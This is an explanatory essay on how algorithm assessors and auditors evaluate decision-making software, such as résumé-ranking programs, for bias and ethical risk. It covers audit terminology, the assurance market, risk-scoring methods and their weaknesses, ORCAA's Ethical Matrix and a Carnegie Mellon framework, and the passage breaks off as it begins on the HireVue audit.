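# Assessing and auditing algorithms for ethical risk: the industry's difficulties and lessons

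## What do algorithm assessors and auditors do?

Algorithm assessors and auditors examine software that makes or influences decisions about people, and report on whether it wrongs or harms them. Employers, banks, hospitals, courts and schools use such software. Most assessors and auditors work for private firms, and usually the company that builds or uses the software chooses and pays them. Some researchers and journalists do similar work without being asked.

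A vendor might sell employers a program that ranks job applicants. The program scores each résumé and sorts the applicants by score, and a recruiter invites people from the top of the list. An *algorithm* is a set of instructions for carrying out a task, and here a computer follows the instructions. The vendor's engineers probably used machine learning, in which a program derives scoring rules from a large number of past applications, rather than writing the rules by hand. Those learned rules are the *machine-learning model*.

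The model alone determines very little about an applicant's chances, which also depend on which past applications the engineers used to train it, what the employer asked for, and whether the recruiter looks below the tenth name on the list. The *algorithmic system* is the algorithm together with the people, data, organisation and purpose around it. Its *stakeholders* are everyone whose rights or interests it could affect, above all the applicants, but also the recruiter, the employer and the vendor.

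Algorithm assessors and auditors seldom write about their work. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (Hasan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) is an exception, based on four years of client work at BABL AI, a consultancy. Hasan and colleagues' contracts required confidentiality, so they invented cases, such as a résumé-ranking program, that keep the main features of real ones.

Hasan and colleagues describe two kinds of work. In an *ethical risk assessment*, assessors identify the ways an algorithmic system could harm people's interests or rights, and rank them. For a vendor of hiring software, these might include rejecting qualified applicants, violating applicants' privacy, and leading recruiters to misread the scores. A *bias assessment* is narrower and more technical. Assessors test whether the algorithm treats groups of people differently, for instance by ranking women below equally qualified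 men. Hasan and colleagues report that concern about bias is often what first leads a company to seek outside help, and that many people seem to think a bias test is all that "Responsible AI" involves.

### Assessment, assurance and audit

People in the field disagree on what to call this work, partly because the word "audit" already had several uses in older fields. Mökander (2023) traces three of them in *Auditing of AI*. Modern financial auditing dates back to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to their investors. Safety auditors check whether a business's practices match its own policies and the law. Social scientists use the word for a kind of field experiment. In a 2004 study, for example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, varying the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names were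 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names.

Auditors' purposes differ as much as their methods. Professional auditors mostly produce comfort, a phrase Mökander takes from Michael Power's book *The Audit Society*, whereas activist researchers run audit studies to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. Someone who fed fictitious résumés to the vendor's program without asking and someone who reviewed the vendor's paperwork at its invitation would both say they had audited the program.

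Carrier and Brown (2021) tried to pin the words down in ForHumanity's *Taxonomy*, by holding the new trade to the accountants' usage. ForHumanity is a US charity that drafts rules for AI audits. Hasan and colleagues adopted the scheme with small changes, and in outline it runs like this:

| | Assessment | Assurance (in the narrow sense) | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | The organisation under evaluation | The public, users or another body outside the organisation | The public, users or another body outside the organisation |
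| Criteria | Often the assessor's own framework, which may go beyond the law | Published guidelines and standards, often not law | Published rules or laws |
| Result | Findings and recommendations | Can be a score, a grade or a written judgement | Compliant or non-compliant |
| Liability for a false finding | None comparable | To the people the report is for | To the people the report is for |

Suppose the vendor worries that its model relies on school names or hobbies, which can act as proxies for race or social class, so it hires a consultancy. The consultants talk to engineers and recruiters, run some tests, and report the problems they find with advice on fixing them. This is an assessment, and a good one may change the product. But the vendor helps decide what the consultants examine, and the consultants have no obligation to the applicants.

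If a law forbids employers to use the program until an outsider has checked it against written requirements, that check is an audit. Hasan and colleagues give New York City's law on hiring software as an example. The auditor works on behalf of applicants and the public, cannot negotiate the requirements, and should not coach the vendor on how to meet them. If the outsider instead graded the vendor against something like the OECD's AI Principles, a set of non-binding international guidelines, Carrier and Brown would call it assurance, because such principles leave too much to judgement for a yes-or-no answer.

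Audit criteria that require a yes-or-no answer can still leave an organisation some choice in how to meet them. Carrier and Brown give the example of a rule that all employees must complete a training course. An auditor can check the fact of whether they all did. The organisation can choose to run the course in a classroom or online, and helping it choose is a consultant's job. A firm that did both jobs would be judging its own advice, which is presumably why ForHumanity's licences bar anyone from auditing and advising the same organisation within twelve months.

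By these tests, very little of the work on the market in 2021 was auditing. Carrier and Brown concluded that most services were assessment or consulting at best, whatever their label. Hasan and colleagues took a compatible view a year later, saying that assessments were the main way anyone examined the social effects of algorithms because there were few laws or settled criteria to audit against. The two views are not independent, since Shea Brown co-wrote both documents and runs BABL AI, which sells assessments. Still, a seller of such services gains little by saying that most of them are not audits.

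The scheme's categories are also less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Carrier and Brown count a company's internal audit department as independent, while Hasan and colleagues classify internal evaluations as assessments. Hasan and colleagues also list the US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 among their examples of audits. Under that bill, companies would carry out and disclose their own impact assessments, which seems closer to assessment than to audit.

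### First, second and third parties

A second set of labels describes how closely the evaluator is connected to the organisation. First-party work is done by an organisation on its own systems, as when the vendor's data scientists test the ranking model. That label is clear, but "second-party" and "third-party" cause considerable confusion.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, classify evaluators by whether they have a contract with the organisation under evaluation. Their paper comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group. Its glossary defines second-party evaluators as those with such a contract and third-party evaluators as those without one, such as an evaluator a government might appoint. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses "third-party"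 more broadly. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says assurance can be done by firms that develop AI, firms that deploy it, and "third-party" providers, so any outside firm counts as a third party. Hasan and colleagues classify evaluators by whom the work is for.

If the vendor pays a consultancy for private advice, DSIT would call the work third-party, but Groves and colleagues would call it second-party, as would Hasan and colleagues. If the vendor pays a firm to check the program against a law and report to the public, DSIT would call that third-party, as would Hasan and colleagues, but Groves and colleagues would call it second-party because the firm has a paid contract with the vendor. Groves and colleagues cite BABL AI's entry "Conducting Third-Party Audits for Automated Employment Decision Tools" in a UK government collection of assurance techniques. By their own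 glossary, any such audit that BABL AI does under contract to the vendor is second-party. Groves and colleagues concede that the line between second-party and third-party audits may not be clear-cut in practice, and that people sometimes call both an "independent audit".

*Assessing AI*, a CDT report (Bogen, 2025), treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on how much control the developer or deployer keeps over which systems the evaluator examines, what questions the evaluator may ask, and whether the findings are made public. This is probably the better approach for judging a particular audit, because two firms with identical contracts may differ a great deal in what their clients let them see and say.

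From here on, *second-party* work is done by outsiders to advise the organisation, and *third-party* work is done by outsiders to judge it on behalf of other people, whoever pays. An *assessment* advises the organisation. An *audit* is an independent evaluation against criteria fixed beforehand, for the benefit of people other than the client. Under this usage, an auditor whom the vendor chose and paid has the same label as an inspector whom a government sent, so the label doesn't show whether the auditor was in fact independent. *Assurance*, as in British government usage, is the umbrella term for all work that measures and reports how far an AI system can be trusted. It covers both assessments and audits, and is broader than assurance in Carrier and Brown's scheme.

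### Who sells the work

In February 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity and by then a director at Twitter, estimated that only about 10 to 20 reputable firms offered reviews of algorithms. Her estimate, reported in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, was one insider's impression and depended partly on which firms she considered reputable. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) put the number of firms supplying AI assurance in the UK alone at 524, with 12,572 employees and about £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of economic output.

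The two figures measure different things. Of DSIT's 524 firms, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified companies that sell assurance alongside other things, and 33 are AI adopters that do assurance in-house. Only 84 are British specialists with assurance as a core offering, and most of those are small. The vendor could not sensibly hire many of the others to judge its ranking program. DSIT's 2025 roadmap repeats the total of 524, puts the number of "UK-based" assurance firms at 161, and describes third-party providers, which it defines broadly, as a relatively small part of the market.

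The number of specialist companies has still grown fast, from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84 in the later one. Even if the two studies defined these companies somewhat differently, that is a large increase. Forecasts of the market's value deserve little weight, because the one for 2035 nearly tripled in under a year. In November 2024 DSIT thought the British market could pass £6.53 billion by then, and ten months later it put the figure at £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to adopting AI come down. In September 2026 the trade association techUK still used the 2024 figures to describe the market in *One year on*.

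The firms come from different backgrounds. BABL AI and ORCAA, which Cathy O'Neil founded, are specialist consultancies. Accountants and security and compliance assessors have also entered the field. Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit ‘wild west’ with first global standard* (2025) reported that members of the Big Four were among the firms launching AI audit services. Schellman, known for checking companies against security standards, now lists AI governance among its assessments in *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026). The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, sells a service for testing algorithms and datasets.

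Software vendors sell tools rather than opinions about algorithms. The start-up Arthur, for example, installs a dashboard that monitors an algorithm in use. If a lender's algorithm began rejecting more women months after launch, the dashboard would alert the lender. Non-profits are harder to classify. ForHumanity writes audit rules and trains people to apply them, while researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League have tested commercial products, including Amazon's face-recognition software, without the companies' involvement. DSIT leaves non-profits and academic institutes out of its count because they do not sell commercial services.

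Services vary accordingly. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, interviewed providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). Larger providers tended to offer a full technical audit with tailored recommendations. Smaller and less experienced ones often offered a governance review, which examines a company's policies and procedures more than its software. Many providers also propose fixes for the weaknesses they find, which makes them advisers in the terms above, whatever they call themselves. The providers told the regulators that there is no universally agreed definition of AI assurance. Even accountants have not kept to the usage that Carrier and Brown wanted everyone to copy. EY's *AI assessments enhancing confidence in AI* (2025) notes that assessments are sometimes called "AI audits" or "AI assurance", and discusses them all together.

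### Why clients buy

Many of the providers the DRCF interviewed said that reputation was their customers' main reason for buying their services, and DSIT's economic analysis also found that most buyers wanted to limit reputational risk. The vendor in the example has this motive because it could lose all its large customers at once if a newspaper reported that its program marks down women.

By 2024, providers were telling the DRCF that demand was shifting noticeably towards work prompted by foreign legislation, above all the EU's AI Act and New York's rule that employers may not use hiring software without a recent bias audit. A company protecting its reputation needs a result it can show to people, whereas one complying with a law needs what the law requires and may see no reason to pay for more.

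Pressure also comes from other businesses. Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, so an employer's purchasing department can require evidence of testing in its contract with the vendor. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), procurement teams are beginning to do this, investors now require assurance evidence before they invest, and insurers consider it when deciding on cover. techUK has an interest in the market's growth and gives no figures for these claims, so it is hard to tell how common these practices are.

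Many companies still do not buy algorithm audits, and some have barely heard of them. In research for DSIT, 98% of British business respondents were familiar with risk assessments, but only 62% with bias audits. Other companies know about audits but avoid them. O'Neil told The Markup in 2021 that she most often lost jobs because of legal advice that once an auditor has found a problem the company cannot fix, the company can no longer say it did not know.

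## How is an ethical risk assessment carried out?

Suppose the vendor of the résumé-ranking program hires a consultancy to assess it. In the procedure Hasan and colleagues describe, the consultants and the vendor first agree on which algorithms and datasets to examine, how much of the vendor's own testing the consultants can reuse, and which findings, if any, the vendor will publish. The consultants then list and rank the ways the program could harm people. They use the ranking to choose bias tests, and revise it based on the results.

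### Listing the harms

The consultants start by working out who the stakeholders are and what could happen to them. Hasan and colleagues usually begin with academic research on similar technology and press reports of people's experiences with the product. They then talk to customers, end users, designers, developers and support staff. In the hiring case, applicants might raise concerns that nobody at the vendor had thought of. Recruiters could explain how they use the scores and what training they had, which may reveal ways the scores could be misread.

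Hasan and colleagues count any damage to a person's rights or interests as a harm, including physical injury, lost property, invasion of privacy, unfair treatment and loss of trust. The people an algorithm scores or sorts usually face the greatest and most direct risk, and the risks to the vendor and the employer mostly follow from what happens to those people. Hasan and colleagues still advise assessors to look for separate harms to everyone else.

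Assessors can't finish listing stakeholders before they start identifying harms, because facts about the system often reveal further stakeholders. For example, if police match faces against a mugshot database made up mostly of people of colour, people of colour are especially likely to suffer from false matches. If a self-driving car's software is poor at recognising small bodies, assessors need to consider children and cyclists separately.

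At this stage the assessors list possible harms without judging how serious or likely they are. Hasan and colleagues separate listing from ranking for two reasons. Assessors who ranked harms while collecting them might drop one that looked unlikely before anyone had investigated it. Assessors also rarely have the time or money to study every harm equally closely, so they need the whole list before they decide which harms to focus on. Hasan and colleagues present this separation as new to the literature, though they would not be surprised if other practitioners worked similarly.

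### Ranking the harms

The assessors next trace each harm to the feature of the product that mainly causes it, and ask how much the product needs that feature. If the harm comes from hobbies acting as a proxy for social class, and the rankings are no worse without them, the vendor can easily remove that risk by leaving hobbies out, whereas it could hardly leave out work experience.

Other harms come from people misunderstanding the software. A recruiter might read a score of 70 as a 70% chance that the applicant will do well in the job, when that isn't what the vendor meant. In Hasan and colleagues' experience, harms to users often came from misunderstandings that clear communication at critical points could have prevented. Training the recruiters might help with these harms, but improving the model would not.

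For each harm the assessors then estimate its magnitude, or severity, and how likely it is, and multiply the two:

*expected risk = severity × likelihood*

Assessors make the same calculation for the closest alternative that does the job without AI. A hiring program that rejects some good applicants may still reject fewer of them than busy recruiters do. Hasan and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which might hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Physical injury would then be a comparatively minor risk, even though each injury is as bad as before. They make an exception for harm that falls unevenly. If the cars' cameras recognised people of colour less reliably, and they therefore suffered a larger share of the injuries than they do with human drivers, the harm would count as significant even if there were fewer injuries in total.

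The result can depend on which alternative the algorithm is compared with, and the vendor has an interest in a weak one. A hiring algorithm can more easily outperform recruiters who glance at each résumé for ten seconds than recruiters who follow a careful scoring guide.

### Choosing the bias tests

Hasan and colleagues insist that a bias assessment cannot start without a risk assessment. There are too many possible tests to run them all, and someone who knows only the code has no good way to choose among them. For an algorithm that screens résumés, assessors use the job's requirements to help decide which items on a résumé are fair evidence of ability. They use the list of harms to decide which groups to compare and which errors to count.

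A hiring program can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a weak applicant whom it ranks highly, and a *false negative* is a strong applicant whom it rejects. A high rate of false positives is a serious concern in medicine or engineering, where an unqualified person can do great damage. A high rate of false negatives unfairly shuts out qualified people and defeats the employer's purpose. The assessors need to calculate these rates separately for each group, because the average can be tolerable even when the rate for one group is very high.

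The risk assessment also depends on the bias tests, because the likelihoods in the first ranking of risks are mostly guesses. Testers can change one item on a résumé at a time, such as the name of a school, to find out how much it affects the applicant's position. They can also compare the results with complaints in interviews and the press. Hasan and colleagues say that assessors need these results to complete the ranking of risks.

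One weakness of this order of work is that the provisional ranking determines what gets tested. If the assessors wrongly rank a harm low, they may never collect the evidence that would move it up. A few inexpensive tests of low-ranked harms would give some protection against this.

### What the test data must contain

Hasan and colleagues set three requirements for test data. It should resemble, as far as possible, the conditions in which people use the algorithm. It should record race, gender and other relevant attributes as each person describes them, so that testers can also examine groups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women. And it should include enough people in the ethically important categories to give statistically significant results.

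Assessors would ideally test the hiring program on a large, varied set of real résumés from people likely to apply for such jobs, because invented résumés can differ from real ones in subtle ways that distort the test. But vendors, especially small ones, often cannot get enough real résumés with the right labels. In that case, Hasan and colleagues narrow down the ways the program might fail and create synthetic data to test for those failures. Such data can show, for example, that the program marks people down for attending a certain school, but not how many real applicants this harms, so it does little to help assessors estimate the likelihood in their risk formula.

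Testers also need correct answers, called *ground truth* in machine learning, to compare with the program's answers. To find out how well an algorithm detects a disease, testers need an independent way of knowing which patients have it. To compare its accuracy across racial groups, they must also know each patient's race. Hasan and colleagues prefer self-identified labels because they think people are usually the best judges of their own race and gender. But asking for these details creates privacy risks, and the vendor might use the answers in ways people did not expect.

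Hiring has no equivalent of a laboratory test for disease. Hasan and colleagues say only that finding an independent, unbiased way to judge the applications "is no trivial matter". The obvious methods all have problems. If testers treat recruiters' past decisions as correct, a program that copies the recruiters' prejudices will score perfectly. If they use later job performance, they learn nothing about the people the employer rejected. They could ask experts to grade the résumés without seeing the program's scores, but the experts would first have to agree on what makes someone qualified.

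That agreement involves ethical choices. O'Neil's consultancy ORCAA gives an example from lending in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). US mortgage lenders rely on FICO credit scores, and white and Asian Americans typically have higher scores than Black and Hispanic Americans. A lender could argue that two applicants with the same score are equally creditworthy, and test for bias on that basis. But mortgage payments have long counted towards the score, while rent payments began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and past housing discrimination helped determine who owns a home. Collecting more data will therefore not settle whether the score is a fair measure of creditworthiness.

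### A worked example

To see how the scoring works, suppose the assessors have decided who is qualified and have test data on 500 qualified applicants, 400 from group A and 100 from group B. The program wrongly rejects 40 people in group A and 20 in group B. Recruiters working without it would wrongly reject 15% of each group. The assessors rate the severity of a wrongful rejection as 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

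| | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | False-negative rate | Risk (severity 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, group A | 400 | 40 | 10% | 0.40 |
| Program, group B | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Program, everyone | 500 | 60 | 12% | 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 |
| Recruiters, either group | 400 or 100 | 60 or 15 | 15% | 0.60 |
| Recruiters, everyone | 500 | 75 | 15% | 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 |

Overall, the program is less harmful than the recruiters, with a risk of 0.48 against 0.60. For group B, however, it is more harmful, with a risk of 0.80 against 0.60. Compared with manual screening, the program wrongly rejects 20 fewer people in group A and 5 more in group B. An assessor who calculated only the overall figure would tell the vendor that its product reduces harm and would miss the increased harm to group B, which is the problem an assessment most needs to find.

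The overall figure also depends on who applies. If the two groups were the same size, the program would wrongly reject 15% of all qualified applicants, the same share as the recruiters, even though its treatment of each group had not changed.

If the test data had contained only 20 qualified people from group B, and the program had wrongly rejected 4 of them, the rate would still be 20% and the risk still 0.80, but the evidence would be much weaker. If the program's true rate for group B were 10%, the same as for group A, it would still reject 4 or more out of 20 about 13% of the time by chance, but 20 or more out of 100 only about 0.2% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 20 runs from about 6% to 44%, so the program might treat group B slightly better than group A or several times worse. The assessors could not conclude that the program is biased, much less that it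 is fair.

Even the larger sample leaves some doubt about the comparison with recruiters. If the program's true rate of wrongful rejection for group B were 15%, the same as the recruiters', 20 or more wrongful rejections out of 100 would occur about one time in ten. The data gives strong evidence that the program treats group B worse than group A, but only moderate evidence that group B would be better off with recruiters. A risk score of 0.80 doesn't show how strong the evidence is for either comparison, so the assessors should report the number of people tested beside it.

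Dividing people into smaller categories makes the problem worse. If half of the 100 people in group B are women, a test of how the program treats those women uses about 50 résumés. In samples this small, adding or removing a few résumés can change the finding, which is one reason Hasan and colleagues fix the test data before testing starts.

### Can one scale hold every harm?

The severity of 4 did not affect any comparison in the example because it multiplies every row of the table. A severity of 2 would have halved all the risks and left their order unchanged. Severity matters when the assessors compare different kinds of harm.

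Suppose the program also collects information from applicants' social-media pages without telling them, and this affects half of all applicants. If the assessors give this invasion of privacy a severity of 2, its risk is 2 × 0.5 = 1.00, and it ranks above the wrongful rejections in group B. If they give it a severity of 1, its risk is 0.50, and it ranks below them. The vendor's priorities therefore depend on the assessors' judgment, since Hasan and colleagues have the assessors set the severity values and do not publish a scale.

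People can often agree on which of two harms is worse without agreeing on how much worse. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a method for ranking AI harms, illustrates this with three levels of harm. People who label incidents may readily agree that a financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience and that bodily harm is worse than either. They would probably disagree about whether the step from inconvenience to financial loss is as large as the step from financial loss to bodily harm. But to multiply severity scores by probabilities, assessors must assume that a harm scored 4 is twice as bad as one scored 2.

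Risk analysts in older fields have had the same difficulty. Many use a *risk matrix*, a table that assigns a priority, such as "medium" or "high", to each combination of frequency and severity categories. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. They can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. When severe events are rare and mild events are common, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

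*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from Cox. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The small leak would be rated negligible in severity and come out as a medium risk, while the large one would come out as high. Yet the small leak releases about 52 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the large one. An assessor could similarly underrate a slight intrusion on privacy that happens to every applicant.

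Hasan and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem if assessors measure likelihood as a percentage rather than putting it in a category, but it does not help with severity. Cox also points out that severity ratings require subjective interpretation, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings.

Defining each severity level precisely helps only to some extent. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on a severity scale from 1 to 5. They defined a "catastrophic" harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.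 They also suspect that some experts concentrated on the harms that were easiest to quantify, such as financial losses. An assessor who has to place privacy, dignity and lost jobs on one scale may similarly be tempted to concentrate on lost wages because they are the easiest to count.

Another objection is that multiplying severity by probability can make rare but very serious harms look minor. A violation with a severity of 5 and a probability of one in a thousand has an expected risk of 0.005, far below that of a trivial annoyance that affects a tenth of applicants. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that this conflicts with the Act, which treats various impacts on people's rights as unacceptable however improbable they are. It accepts that risks to rights can be quantified, but recommends considering severity first and then balancing the remaining risk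 against the system's purpose. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a non-binding method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, draws on the concepts of scale, scope, probability and reversibility. Hasan and colleagues' formula has no separate term for reversibility, which can matter a great deal. For example, nobody can make leaked medical records private again, whereas a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere.

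Three members of Hasan's team had earlier reported two ratings side by side instead of multiplying them, in *The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021). They score an algorithm on features such as bias, accuracy and security, and separately rate how relevant each feature is to each stakeholder's interests. For software that grades students' essays, they rate bias as highly relevant to a student's interest in fair treatment but of low relevance to the student's privacy. A pair such as "low, high" means that the algorithm performs badly on a feature that matters a lot to the interest in question.

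These two values are not severity and likelihood, but assessors could report severity and likelihood in the same way. A vendor learns more from "Severity 4, likelihood 20%, 100 people tested" than from "0.80", and a reader who disagrees about the severity can substitute another figure. The product is a poor basis for deciding whether privacy matters more than jobs, but it is still useful for comparing one kind of harm across groups, or between the program and the recruiters, because the severity then cancels out.

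Whatever the format, someone has to rate how severe each risk is. Saeri and colleagues used the *Delphi method*, in which panel members give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then change their ratings. Assessors could use a small Delphi panel to avoid depending on one consultant's opinion. But Saeri and colleagues' panel consisted of AI experts, who judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to the risks. Hasan and colleagues interview stakeholders to discover harms, and could easily also ask them how severe those harms are.

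### ORCAA's Ethical Matrix

ORCAA gives more weight to stakeholders' own accounts of harm. Its method, the *Ethical Matrix*, adapts a framework that Ben Mepham devised for bioethics. O'Neil (2023) describes three steps in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum on AI. First, the auditors define who uses the algorithm, on whom and for what decisions. Next, they ask each group of stakeholders how the system could fail or succeed for them. Finally, they check whether each concern is real and decide which need attention first. Like Hasan and colleagues, they collect concerns before ranking them.

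The auditors put the results in a table with a row for each stakeholder group and a column for each concern. They colour a cell red if the group could suffer grave harm or the algorithm would break a firm rule, such as a law against discrimination. Yellow means some ethical worry and green means none. ORCAA's example is a payments company that uses an algorithm to block suspicious transactions. A false alarm freezes an honest customer's account, which is a major problem for the customer and a moderate one for the company. A missed fraud hurts the company but doesn't affect honest customers. The table shows that making the algorithm stricter would shift harm from the company to its customers.

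In the hiring example, groups A and B would have separate rows, so the 20% rate in group B would be visible even if the overall average were good. The matrix can also include benefits, which helps the auditors check that a new system works at least as well as the one it replaces.

The auditors still have to judge severity when they use colours. They choose a colour by considering how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. The number of people can mislead them when groups differ in size. The program wrongly rejects 40 people in group A and only 20 in group B, so group A would appear to have the bigger problem if the auditors compared only the counts. Colours also do not show which of two red cells is worse, which a vendor with a limited budget may need to know.

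ORCAA also applies the matrix to Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in May 2023 after it gave users harmful diet advice. The matrix has separate rows for website visitors in general and for those with eating disorders. ORCAA marks two concerns red, that bad advice could directly harm people with eating disorders and that a public failure could damage the association's reputation. It suggests that testers then try to provoke the chatbot into giving such advice. Hasan and colleagues also recommend using a risk assessment to choose tests.

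According to ORCAA, an audit of this kind could have avoided the failure. That may be true, but the example is weak evidence for it. As ORCAA acknowledges, it drew up the table after the event and imagined the stakeholders' concerns instead of interviewing anyone. It already knew how the chatbot had failed, so it could easily put that failure in a red cell.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried out on real systems. They examine how an organisation built and runs a system as well as how the system performs. They call this "assurance", in a narrower sense than the British government's. They say it can take place throughout development and aims at improvement, whereas audits mostly look back at a finished system to find faults. By "third-party"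 they mean anyone outside the team responsible for the system. Because the work ends in recommendations to the organisation, it is close to what Hasan and colleagues call an assessment.

The evaluator first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of the communities that the system affects. The evaluator interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring, and collects data, code and documents. The evaluator then grades the system on about 40 topics, using a table that describes four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each topic gets one grade for the organisation's process and another for the outcome.

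Some of these topics match steps in Hasan and colleagues' procedure. One covers risks, harms and ways of reducing them. Another covers alternatives to AI, where Kim and colleagues ask for more than Hasan and colleagues do. A team that has looked only at the existing way of doing the job gets the second-lowest grade for its process, and only a team that has explored several alternatives in depth can get the highest. The vendor could not earn the highest grade if it compared its program only with hurried recruiters.

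The overall rating also has four levels. The lowest means the evaluator did not get enough access to judge the system, and the highest means the system meets best practice. The weakest stage sets the overall rating, so excellent modelling cannot make up for having no plan to deal with harm. This prevents the kind of averaging that hid group B's problem. But all the topics have equal weight, so a team that kept no accessible records of one stage would get the same overall rating as a team whose system posed severe and likely harms that nobody had tried to reduce. The rating shows an organisation where its practices are weak, but it does not rank the harms, so an evaluator would still need a procedure like Hasan and colleagues' to rank them.

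Kim and colleagues tested the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Members of the research team did the evaluations themselves, interviewing four people about the first system and seven about the second. They revised the framework based on the first evaluation before starting the second.

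The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software alone would probably have missed. The company had started the document tool largely because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and it had little evidence that the project was feasible. In one of the two projects, the developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know what effect it had on people but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost staff and, with them, knowledge of earlier decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that evaluators may be most useful early, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

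This is evidence that the interviews can reveal problems, but the trials left much of the framework untested. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documents that evaluators need to grade outcomes. They had no comparison group and did not follow either organisation to see whether it improved. Even so, this is more evidence than many similar tools seem to have. Hasan and colleagues report no trial of their procedure, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no evidence of usefulness for about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI.

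Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, whom they found through professional contacts and referrals. The experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation, without using it. Most considered it sound and thought experienced professionals could learn it easily. They disagreed about how often evaluators would make mistakes, and one warned that for a risky system the mistakes could be "quite severe". Another repeatedly said the framework was too general. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an evaluation by outsiders, since internal teams know the business and the system better.

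Some of the people interviewed about the two systems had trouble with the questions, especially those without a technical background. One user of the housing tool, who worked directly with people in need of housing, understood the framework in theory but was not sure they had helped. They also doubted that the people they worked with would understand the questions. Kim and colleagues did not interview anyone from that group. They recommend rewording the questions for people without technical knowledge. ORCAA's opening question to stakeholders, "How could this system fail for you?", would be a reasonable place to start.

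## How much of the system should be examined, and with what access?

Before assessors test anything, they and the client have to agree on the *scope*, meaning what the assessors will and won't examine. Hasan and colleagues reopen that agreement once, after the ethical risk assessment, when they may propose extra tests for risks that nobody had thought of. The client has to agree to those too, and after that nobody may change the scope. This rule stops a client from dropping a test once the results look bad, but the client can still refuse a test before the scope is fixed.

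Even a simple product leaves a lot to agree on. The vendor of the résumé-ranking program may train a separate model for each customer and each type of job. Alex Engler, a fellow at the US think tank Brookings, estimates in its *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that such vendors might produce hundreds or thousands of models a year, probably too many to audit one by one. Engler suggests that auditors take a random sample, perhaps with separate samples for different kinds of job. If the vendor picks a single model instead, a good result is weak evidence about the others.

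An audit of one version of a system may also be out of date within months. Andrew Burt of bnh.ai, a firm that offers algorithm audits, told VentureBeat that one-time audits help only up to a point, because the data and the models change and companies reuse models for other purposes.

Assessors also have to decide whether to examine the vendor's product or an employer's use of it, and the choice can change the result. A common US test uses the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Suppose the vendor's model ranks 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and two employers use the same ranking. One interviews the top half, which contains 520 men and 480 women, so its impact ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92 and it passes. The other interviews only the top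 tenth, which contains 130 men and 70 women, so its ratio is 0.07 ÷ 0.13 = 0.54, well below the threshold.

Vendors can pass responsibility to their customers. HireVue sells hiring software, and its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) directs candidates who want to challenge a decision to the employer, since the employer configures the platform and makes the final choice. But a change in a vendor's algorithm affects every customer, as Frida Polli of the vendor Harver argued in Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. An audit of the vendor can find a fault for all customers at once, but would miss an individual employer's choice of cut-off. Hasan and colleagues think assessors should examine the whole system, following the product from the vendor through the employer to the people who use it.

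### The HireVue audit

The best-known dispute over scope concerns HireVue. Employers use its software to interview and test job applicants, and some of its algorithms once analysed applicants' faces as well as their answers. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020, and that spring ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, carried out an audit for the company.

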